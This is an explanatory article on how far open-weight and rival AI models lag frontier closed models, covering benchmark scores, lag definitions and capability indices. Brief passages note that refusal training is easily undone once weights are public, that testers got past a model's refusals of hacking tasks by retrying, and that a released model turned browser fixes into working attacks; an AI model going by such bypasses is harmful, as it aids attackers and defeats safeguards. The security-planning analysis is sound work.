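# How Many Months Open-Weight and Rival AI Models Trail the Frontier

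## Closed, open-weight and follower models

The companies that build the most capable AI models mostly keep them on their own computers and sell access. Some months later, a rival company builds a model of similar ability, or one appears that anyone can download. This delay is called the lag. Research groups and government bodies measure it because security teams, regulators and the leading developers base plans on it. The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached by a given date, and the public frontier counts only released models. A follower is a developer or model that reaches a level after the frontier has passed it.

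### Weights, and who controls them

A language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers gradually to improve the model's output, and the finished model uses them to turn a user's text into a reply. The program that does the arithmetic is relatively short and not secret, so anyone who has the weights effectively has the model. DeepSeek V4, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Fortune (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion, which take up about 5.6 terabytes of storage, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report by 问舟 (2026) for a Chinese technology site.

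The developer of a closed model does not release its weights. Customers send text to computers run by the developer or a partner and get text back. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. For example, Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face includes a few lines of code that download the model and start it. Open-weight is a weaker condition than open source, which by its standard definition also requires an account of the training data. In *The state of open source AI* (2026), Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided this account. The distinction hardly matters for the lag, since the weights are enough to run and retrain a model.

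Because a closed developer holds the weights, it can watch what people ask for, screen requests and replies with separate programs called classifiers, ban users, and repair a safeguard after someone finds a way round it. It can decide who gets which version. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to any user, while organisations working in those fields must apply for access to Mythos. A closed developer can also withdraw a model, as Anthropic did with earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*).

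Monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, so they don't work on a copy of a model on somebody else's machine. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers lose these options permanently once they release the weights. The main remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo it easily. In UK AISI's own tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

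Developers also can't fully withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights. Moonshot AI will retire its older K2 models from its own service by the end of December 2026, according to TrustList's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, but downloaded copies will still run. Size makes the largest models harder to run, because no ordinary computer can hold several terabytes, but people can get around this by renting hardware. UK AISI, for example, ran its open-weight tests through hosting services other than the developers' own.

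An open-weight developer therefore has to take its precautions before release. Z.ai, another Chinese company, launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security holes than planned, and the company wanted to harden it first. It released the weights two weeks later (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Moonshot AI cut hacking data before it released the weights of K3.1 Pro (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). It is unclear how much such measures achieve. An October 2026 entry in *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the hardened GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users.

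Many users want a model that its developer can't control. They can keep their data in-house, adapt the model to their own work and build on it knowing that no supplier can change or discontinue it. Some kinds of safety research also need the weights. Open-weight models are often cheaper as well. One long hacking exercise cost UK AISI roughly $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, against an estimated $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro at list prices.

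### The main models in December 2026

Three American companies lead with closed models: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra for demanding professional work and the cheaper Sol for everyday use (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Google announced Gemini 4 Argon (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon: our next era of frontier intelligence*) and opened it to everyone two weeks later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon: Built to solve your hardest problems*). It then introduced the cheaper Gemini 4 Neon (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*), which has already replaced Argon in the Gemini app (Constantin, 2026, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*).

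The best-known developers of open-weight models, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, are Chinese. On 1 December, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for software engineering and office tasks. Buyers can use it through Amazon's cloud or download the weights and customise them (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Some open-weight models have two release dates because the developer sold access before publishing the weights. Moonshot AI, for example, made Kimi K3.1 Pro available as a service on the day it announced the model and promised the weights by 4 November (*Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 5 November, Beijing time (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*).

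| Model | Developer | Launch | Weights public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | 9 November 2026 | No | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI (US) | 17 November 2026 | No | Rojas |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google (US) | 13 October 2026 (general release) | No | Kavukcuoglu |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google (US) | 18 November 2026 | No | Kavukcuoglu |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 23 October 2026 | 5 November 2026 | Moonshot AI; TechNode |
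| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 14 August 2026 | 28 August 2026 | Cornelißen |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | April 2026 | April 2026 | UK AISI |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon (US) | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 | Millward |

### What a benchmark score is

Claiming that one model has caught up with another requires testing both. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results, and a model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. On DeepSWE, a public software engineering benchmark, the score is the share of tasks a model solves at its first attempt. In a table published with Ergo's launch, Amazon (2026) lists DeepSWE scores of 75.2 for Claude Fable 5.2, 77.9 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 74.2 for Ergo. On other benchmarks, graders mark the work against a list of criteria, or models receive an Elo rating, a system from chess in which a model gains points by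 beating others in direct comparison.

A single benchmark can give a badly misleading picture of the gap. Open-weight models have caught up on DeepSWE, but on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work also included in Amazon's table, Fable 5.2 scores 70.2, K3.1 Pro 35.7 and Ergo 21.3.

Scores also depend on who runs the test and how. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, Moonshot AI reported 65.7 for K3.1 Pro, while Amazon got 63.3 for the same model. Testers choose how many attempts to allow, how much text the model may produce and what software to run it with, and each choice can change the score. UK AISI, for instance, gives a model five attempts at each of its short hacking tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt.

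A model may also have seen the test questions during training, because developers train on enormous amounts of text that can include published test tasks, by accident or otherwise. Amazon therefore also tested the models on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of Ergo's training. Ergo beats K3.1 Pro on all three of these in-house tests, while K3.1 Pro wins on eight of the nine public ones. The public scores may overstate how good K3.1 Pro is, or Ergo may just be better suited to Amazon's kind of work, as would be expected, but the table doesn't show which explanation is right.

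Testers try to even out such quirks by combining many benchmarks into one index. A widely quoted example is the Intelligence Index, published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 23 October 2026 it gave 58 points to Claude Opus 5.5, 55 to K3.1 Pro and 53 each to GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called this the first time that a model about to become open-weight had scored so highly against the frontier. Within four weeks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released newer models. A score gap, the difference in points between the best closed model and the best follower on one date, does not by itself show how far behind the follower is in time. The three-point gap here could represent a few weeks of progress or half a year, depending on how fast scores are rising.

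### Three comparisons that overlap

People who write about the lag often run together three comparisons that answer different questions.

The distinction between open and closed models is whether the public can download the weights. People concerned about misuse need this distinction, because a developer loses control of a capability only when the weights are public. A Chinese company that keeps its model closed can ban users, just as an American one can.

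The comparison between Chinese and American models matters to governments that think in terms of national advantage. In this comparison, a Chinese model counts from the day it exists, whether or not its maker publishes the weights.

The lag between second-tier and leading developers is the time the next company takes to reach a level that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has already reached, regardless of that company's nationality or whether its models are open. A leading company considering slowing down would want this figure, since the rival that overtakes it might be in the same city and might publish nothing.

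The three lags nearly coincided in 2026 because the same few models trailed in all of them. The American leaders kept their best models closed. The Chinese developers closest behind them published their weights, and open-weight developers elsewhere were mostly weaker. Mozilla recorded that the top four models in the Intelligence Index of 1 September were closed and the next four open. It also found that eight of the ten models that handled the most text in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many models, were open-weight. Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. A study that compared the best Kimi or GLM model with the best Claude was therefore measuring roughly all three lags at once, and any of the three labels could be applied to the result.

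Chinese models and open-weight models were never exactly the same group. For nearly two weeks nobody outside Moonshot AI could download K3.1 Pro, so it counted towards the Chinese lag but not the open-weight lag. Open-weight models also come from other countries. Amazon's table includes Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Meta's Muse Spark Open from the United States, and Mistral Large 4 from France. Ergo beats all three on every coding test in the table, and it comes close enough to K3.1 Pro on several of them that the best open-weight model may not stay Chinese. American companies do not always lead Chinese ones, either. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) noted that K3.1 Pro, when it appeared, passed both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Meta's new Muse Wonder on the Intelligence Index, which made Meta a follower of a Chinese company on that measure.

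### Why the delay matters

The open-weight lag puts a rough limit on how long a new capability stays with developers who can restrict it. Suppose a closed model can break into company networks in April and an open-weight model can do the same in October. For those six months, the closed developer can ban attackers and offer the model to defenders first. After that, anyone with enough hardware can use the same ability without supervision. UK AISI describes the interval as preparation time for defenders of computer systems. It had in mind April 2026, when two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing. If a leading developer withholds a dangerous capability or builds safeguards around it, the benefit lasts only until a follower releases the same capability without safeguards.

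Estimates of the lag published in 2026 range from about two months to about ten. Epoch AI alone put the open-weight lag at four months for general capability in May, and at six to seven months for hacking in October. These estimates are mostly based on models from the same few companies. The range matters because a large organisation could hardly find and repair its weak points in two months but could do a good deal of that work in ten.

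## What it means to be a number of months behind

Estimates of the lag range from two months to ten, partly because people calculate it differently. Two people who both say "four months behind" may have subtracted different pairs of dates, or one may be quoting the figure for a single day and the other an average over half a year.

### Two lags and a score gap

For a given test, let C(t) be the best score of any closed model released by date t, and O(t) the best score of any open-weight model released by then. Both are records, so they never fall, and they rise in steps on the days when better models are released.

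The score gap is the difference between the two records on the same date:

G(t) = C(t) − O(t)

The backward-looking lag is the age of the level that open-weight models have now reached. To find it, look for the earliest date s on which the closed record was at least as high as today's open record, and count the time since then:

B(t) = t − min{s : C(s) ≥ O(t)}

The forward-looking lag starts at today's closed record and runs until the first date u on which an open-weight model reaches it:

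F(t) = min{u : O(u) ≥ C(t)} − t

In both formulas, min means the earliest date that meets the condition in braces. A security team that has just seen a closed model gain a dangerous skill wants to know F, which is how long it has to prepare, but it can only look up B.

Sometimes the same interval is both a forward-looking and a backward-looking lag. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model (a model that writes out long working before it answers). DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model of about the same level, on 20 January 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) puts R1 130 days behind at release, which is the time between those two dates. This is a forward-looking lag when measured from September, when nobody could yet know it, and a backward-looking lag when measured from January, when anyone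 could work it out.

A chart of the lag over time can plot this gap at either date. A point at September 2024 shows how long o1-preview's lead lasted, and a point at January 2025 shows how far behind open-weight models were when R1 came out. Either works if the chart is consistent, but the September convention can't give a final figure for recent frontier models that no open-weight model has matched yet.

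### Waits that have not finished

Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026. On 3 December it led the closed models with 368 points on the scale Raschka uses, and the best open-weight model had 337. So Fable 5.2's forward-looking lag was censored, the statistical term for a wait that hasn't ended. It was at least 24 days, and it could turn out to be two months or a year.

Averaging only the finished waits, and leaving out records that followers have not yet matched, makes the lag look too short. Suppose a closed developer sets records on 1 January, 1 March, 1 May and 1 July, and followers will take four, six, eight and ten months to match them. On 1 September two of the waits have ended, and their average is five months, while the true average of all four is seven. Counting the other two at their length so far, four months and two, lowers the average further, to four months.

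The bias exists even if waits aren't getting longer. A record set three months ago has a finished wait only if followers matched it within three months, so the recent end of the chart contains only short waits. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and their methods can treat the time elapsed so far as a minimum for an unfinished wait.

The simpler solution is to date each interval by when the follower caught up. Every wait that ended by today is complete, so today's figure is comparable with last year's. But the figure describes waits that began some time ago. It forecasts the next wait only if followers keep their pace, and past lags are a poor guide to whether they will. Around June 2026, *Prediction* (2026), a half-joking blog post by the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to past lags on the Intelligence Index and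 projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December. On that day Raschka, using a related index, counted a lag of 93 days.

### Turning points into months

The lag and the score gap are connected by the speed of the frontier. Suppose the closed record rises steadily by r points a month. Today's open record equals the closed record of B months ago, and since then the closed record has risen by r × B points. That rise is the score gap, so

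G ≈ r × B, and therefore B ≈ G ÷ r

If the frontier gains 2 points a month, a gap of 8 points is a lag of four months. If progress doubles to 4 points a month and followers stay four months behind, the gap grows to 16 points. The lag in months is unchanged, even though the leaders' customers now have twice the advantage over people who use downloaded models. When progress is slow, even a small gap can take a long time to close.

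From January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points. For January to May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. On these rounded figures, the lag grew by a third, but the gap grew by only a seventh.

The figures above are on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale built from many benchmarks. Epoch AI explains that the index's absolute values mean nothing by themselves. The scale is linear, so a 10-point step should be equally impressive at 100 and at 140, but someone still has to decide how big an improvement 10 points is. A lag in months avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the lag as long as the models stay in the same order.

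The score gap between two models can change even when the models don't. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in its Intelligence Index, and the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 grew from 3 points to 12. K3.1 Pro also went from 2 points above GPT-6 Astra to 11 below it. A revision like this can change the lag in months as well.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro from one day to the next

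Raschka needed a scale that stayed the same over several years, which ruled out the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 66 on that index on 1 September, but at 53 by late October, after the tests had changed. He used the firm's Progress Index instead. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, this index estimates general capability across all the firm's tests using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the models' ability and the tests' difficulty together.

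For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open-weight model's weights became public. K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level that Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Its weights came out on 4 November (already 5 November in Beijing), so the lag at release was 64 days. He then repeated the calculation for 3 December. K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown by 29 days to 93.

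The model was just as good in December as in November. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in between, but this did not affect the lag, which would have been 93 days on 3 December even if no closed developer had published anything since September. The release widened the score gap on 9 November, and the gap then stayed the same.

The backward-looking lag therefore follows a sawtooth pattern, rising by one day every day and dropping when a better open-weight model appears. The scores and dates that Epoch AI published with its May estimate include an example from early 2026. In the table below, the lag runs from the first closed model with an equal or higher score.

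| Date in 2026 | Best open-weight model (ECI score) | First closed model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Kimi K2.5 (148.22), new | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 173 days |
| 6 April | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5 | 242 days |
| 7 April | GLM-5.1 (149.94), new | GPT-5 | 243 days |
| 19 April | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5 | 255 days |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 (151.60), new | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 153 days |

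Measuring only on release days captures the lag at its lowest, before it grows again. If a follower is L days behind at release and holds the open record for P days, the lag averages about L + P/2 over that time. From 27 January to 19 April, the lag was 173 days at release and averaged 214 days. Raschka's 64 days for K3.1 Pro is a release-day figure and Epoch AI's four months is a daily average, so the two would differ even if they used the same scores.

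GLM-5.1 was a better model than K2.5 but did not reduce the lag, because it scored 149.94 and GPT-5 had scored 150.00. With 0.07 points more, it would have passed GPT-5, and the lag that day would have been counted from Gemini 3 Pro, making it 140 days instead of 243. Epoch AI's margins of error for GLM-5.1 and GPT-5 are about ten points wide, so a difference far too small to measure changed the lag by more than three months.

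Epoch AI deals with this by allowing near-ties. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the frontier model was not clearly better. It recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counts the open-weight model as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of the reruns. This gives the average lag of four months. If the open-weight model must have the strictly higher score, the average is six months. Reports of "four months" and "six months" may therefore be based on the same models, tests and period.

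The steps also make the two lags differ. When Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April, it was the first open-weight model to pass GPT-5, which had been out for 256 days. Its backward-looking lag was only 153 days, because it ranked between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and that lag is counted from the release of the later model, Gemini 3 Pro. Whenever a follower ranks between two closed records, the wait it ends is longer than its backward-looking lag. For a defender who began preparing when GPT-5 came out, the relevant number is 256 days.

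For the same reason, dividing the gap by the rate of progress gives only a rough answer. On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35 and left K2.6 7.75 points behind. The frontier had gained 5.90 points in the 156 days since Gemini 3 Pro, or about 1.15 a month. Dividing the gap by that rate gives a lag of 6.7 months, but the two releases were only 5.1 months apart. The results differ because Gemini 3 Pro was already 1.85 points above K2.6's level when it was released, so those points count toward the gap but not toward the progress made in the 156 days.

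### Cases that strain the definition

The lag can differ from one test to another. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, K3.1 Pro has the highest score of any model Artificial Analysis tested, at 67%, so open-weight models lead closed ones there. On HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard reasoning and knowledge questions, K3.1 Pro scores 37% against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. The formulas work for either test, or for an index that combines them, as long as C and O are scores on the same test or index. A lead on a single test can also be brief. In July the earlier Kimi K3 was third on Artificial Analysis's full index but first on AutomationBench-AA, one of the firm's office-work tests, with 53% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By late October Gemini 4 Argon led AutomationBench-AA with 78%.

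A trailing model can draw level on the Progress Index by working much longer on each answer, because the index uses each model's highest-scoring setting. Most current models have an effort setting that controls how long they work on a problem, and it can matter as much as a new generation of model. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum, which costs ten times as much per task. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 came within 31 Elo points of Claude Fable 5 on a private test of office work, but took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model.

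Leaders do the same thing, though. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* shows that the model produced 275 million tokens on the index, against a median of 72.8 million for comparable models, and cost $26.54 per task, the most of any model listed. Using the highest setting for both sides is consistent, and probably right for anyone worried about a determined attacker who will pay what it takes. To measure when a skill becomes cheap enough to spread widely, it would be better to fix a budget per task and let C and O be the best scores within it. This could make the lag longer or shorter.

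Moonshot AI sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the weights, so the Chinese lag at release was 52 days and the open-weight lag was 64. Whether a model counts as open-weight during such a wait can make a big difference to the score gap. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis listed K3.1 Pro as the top open-weight model with 46 points, while noting that its weights were not out yet. The best models available for download had 32. The open-weight gap that day was 12 points if K3.1 Pro counted and 26 if it did not. For misuse, 26 is the right figure, because until 4 November Moonshot AI could still have decided not to publish the weights.

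When the leading model is taken off the market, the score gap can change while the lag in months stays the same. In mid-June 2026 Claude Fable 5 headed the Intelligence Index with 60 points, but Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that nobody could use it at the time. The best available model had 56. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), from the same week, uses Raschka's release-day formula and puts the open-weight GLM-5.2, at 51 points, 3.4 months behind, because GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. Counting Fable 5 widens the score gap from 5 points to 9, but the lag is 3.4 months either way. Fable 5's withdrawal will affect the lag once a follower reaches its level, because someone then has to decide whether to count from Anthropic's first release of the model or from when customers could use it again.

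## Combining many benchmarks into one capability scale

Measuring a lag over several years requires a scale on which models from 2023 and 2026 both have meaningful scores. Epoch AI finds that single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and the test no longer separates them. In spring 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, which leaves later models at most four points to gain.

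A much harder test has the opposite problem, because older models all score close to zero on it. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off in writing a 1,000-question test. If the questions are about equally difficult, the test separates models near that level very well but is of little use for others. If the difficulty varies widely, the test covers more models but has few questions at each level, so the results are noisy.

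Testers also don't run every model on every test. New benchmarks appear after old models have dropped out of use, and results for new models take months to accumulate. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out on 24 April 2026, and in Epoch AI's data from late May it still had no score on the general index.

### Item response theory

Exam boards have long used item response theory (IRT) to compare students who sat different papers. CAISI applies the simplest version to AI models. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

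p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance rises to 73%, and at two units above, to 88%. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and their natural logarithm is θ − δ, the model's ability minus the task's difficulty.

A small invented example shows how a fit works. An old model, A, and a newer model, B, have taken both an easy test and a hard test of the same length. The newest model, C, has taken only the hard test. We assume all tasks within a test are equally difficult. Only differences between θ and δ matter, so we can set the easy test's difficulty to 0.

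| Model | Easy test: actual score (fitted) | Hard test: actual score (fitted) | Fitted ability θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% (53%) | 10% (7%) | 0.14 |
| B | 90% (87%) | 25% (28%) | 1.86 |
| C | not taken (98%) | 75% (75%) | 3.89 |

A's scores alone imply that the hard test is 2.2 units harder than the easy one, while B's imply 3.3. The fitted values are the ones that make all the results together most likely. They put the difference at 2.79 units and miss each of A's and B's scores by about three percentage points. C was never run on the easy test, but it can be placed on the same scale as A because A and B were run on both tests. If no model had been run on both, there would be no way to compare the tests.

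CAISI fitted this model to 35 AI models and 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five fields (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a field. It also controlled how much text each AI model could process and the software it ran with.

### What CAISI's points mean

CAISI reports ability in Elo points, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. CAISI estimates that this gap equals about eight months.

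If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance. If V4 Pro has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 should have a 61% chance. CAISI gives each score a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the scores is about 420 to 500 points, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 11 to 18.

The factor of 14 applies to the odds of solving an individual task, and the odds ratio between overall benchmark scores is usually much smaller. On SWE-Bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 81% and V4 Pro 74%, an odds ratio of only 1.5. This is partly because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 Pro solves half the tasks in a test 98% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, for a score of 50%. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 gains almost nothing on the easy half and reaches 22% on the hard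 half, so it scores 61%, only 11 percentage points higher despite being far more capable.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses scores on whole benchmarks instead of results on single tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks, linking them through models tested on more than one. The index is based on the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper and contributed researchers, but Epoch AI runs the index independently.

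Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. CAISI's version has no slope term, which is the main mathematical difference. A benchmark with a steeper slope separates models more sharply, but over a narrower range of capability.

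Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on it. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the same improvement takes about 35 points. Under the formula, if a follower scores 50% on both tests, a leader 8 ECI points ahead should score about 84% on ARC-AGI and 65% on WeirdML.

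The fit uses only benchmark scores and ignores release dates, developers and computing power, so any lag in the index comes from the scores rather than from an assumption that models improve over time. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near the floor or ceiling are weak evidence of its ability. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

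Epoch AI's data are less uniform than CAISI's because it runs some tests itself and takes other scores from independent leaderboards and developers' own reports. It acknowledges that developers may pick flattering results, but says the other two sources reduce the effect. Combining sources gives it a far longer history than any one tester could produce by rerunning every test.

In November 2026 Epoch AI adopted a Bayesian version of its statistical method, which produces a range of plausible scores for each model and the probability that one model is better than another (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). For example, it estimates a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average.

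Scores also change when new results arrive, because Epoch AI refits everything together. OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 in the October 2025 data and 147 in the May 2026 data. GPT-5 stayed at 150 because it is one of the scale's two fixed points. The gap between the two models therefore shrank from about 6 points to under 3, although neither model had changed.

### Averages of scores

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis is a weighted average of scores on a fixed set of tests. The calculation is easy to follow and requires no theory of model ability or test difficulty. But every model has to be run on every test, and the index is useful only as long as its tests are.

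An average also treats all percentage points alike. A lead of 55% to 45% on one test counts as much as a lead of 95% to 85% on another with the same weight, even though the leader's odds of answering correctly are 1.5 times the follower's in the first case and 3.4 times in the second. As models approach the maximum score on some tests, the differences between their scores shrink, and followers appear to catch up.

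Artificial Analysis deals with this by replacing tests. In June 2026 its index included three tests of agents (models that carry out tasks by using software): GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench Hard and Tau2-bench Telecom. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 was at the frontier on all three. The nine tests that Artificial Analysis lists for version 5.0 include AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and HLE-Diamond, but none of those three earlier tests.

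This keeps the index useful for choosing among current models, but scores from different versions can't be compared. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 60 in April, 6 points ahead of the best open-weight models. Claude Opus 5.5, a later and stronger model, scored only 58 in October. The Progress Index avoids this problem because it uses item response theory.

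Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects that averages can also completely hide a dramatically worse result on one test. When open-weight models seemed closer than ever to the leading models on the Intelligence Index, he guessed that the index had become somewhat unrepresentative of the frontier.

### Epoch AI's two estimates

Epoch AI has used the ECI twice to estimate the general lag of open-weight models. In October 2025, Epoch AI's Luke Emberson compared the record scores of closed and open-weight models since January 2023. For each level that both had reached, he measured the time between closed models reaching it and open-weight models reaching it, then averaged these times. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, which Epoch AI published as around three months. The average score gap was 7 points, with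 an interval from 0 to 14.

Emberson counted a model as having caught up if the difference in scores was too small to be statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for instance, scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, so it counted as catching up after about 14 months. The gap varied widely around its average. In summer 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was statistically level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

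In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Emberson repeated the analysis for 1 January to 28 May. This time Epoch AI averaged over days instead of levels, and found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11). It compared the 8-point gap to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind. Four months is well within the October estimate's interval, and the change of method could explain some of the increase. Averaging over capability levels tends to understate the lag because it omits levels that open-weight models have not yet matched. Averaging over days avoids this bias.

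The score gaps aren't strictly comparable either. In October, Epoch AI described 7 points as similar to the step from o3 to GPT-5, but that step was less than 3 points on the May scores. Measuring how much the gap had changed would require recalculating one of the two gaps with the other's data.

In the May estimate, a follower also passes the 5% rule for near-ties more easily when its score is noisier. Among open-weight models in the May data, the interval is 14 points wide for GLM-4.6 and 9 points wide for DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version. A poorly tested follower can therefore appear closer to the frontier than a well-tested one of the same ability. The rule is reasonable for asking whether a follower has plausibly caught up, but it tends to produce shorter lags.

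Mozilla put the gap between open-weight models and the frontier at five ECI points on 1 September 2026. According to Bogaart and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra later held the record at 169, and Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 174 on 9 November. An open-weight model would have to match Astra's 169 to bring the gap back to five points.

The highest score by a closed model rose from 159 (GPT-5.5 Pro, in April) to 174 (Fable 5.2), about 2.2 points a month, compared with about 1.15 a month over the preceding winter. Changes in method and data may account for a point or two of the rise. A gap of 8 points is roughly three and a half months at the faster pace and seven at the slower one, so the average gap of 8 points from May can't simply be carried forward as a lag of four months.

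### How a small error in the score becomes months

The ECI's margins of error matter more for the lag than for the score gap, because the frontier score rises in steps. After GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, the highest closed-model score barely rose for more than three months. GPT-5 Pro added 0.21 points in October, and Gemini 3 Pro added 3.24 on 18 November.

Kimi K2.6's lag at release was 153 days, counted from Gemini 3 Pro. This figure is based on a score of 151.60 for K2.6, but Epoch AI's interval for that score runs from 148.44 to 159.28. The table below shows how the lag would change for different scores within this interval if the closed models' scores stayed the same.

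| K2.6's score | First closed model at that level | Lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 148.44 to 150.00 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 256 days |
| 150.01 to 150.21 | GPT-5 Pro, 7 October 2025 | 195 days |
| 150.22 to 153.45 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 153 days |
| 153.46 to 154.19 | GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 130 days |
| 154.20 to 155.89 | Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February 2026 | 74 days |
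| 155.90 to 156.63 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | 60 days |
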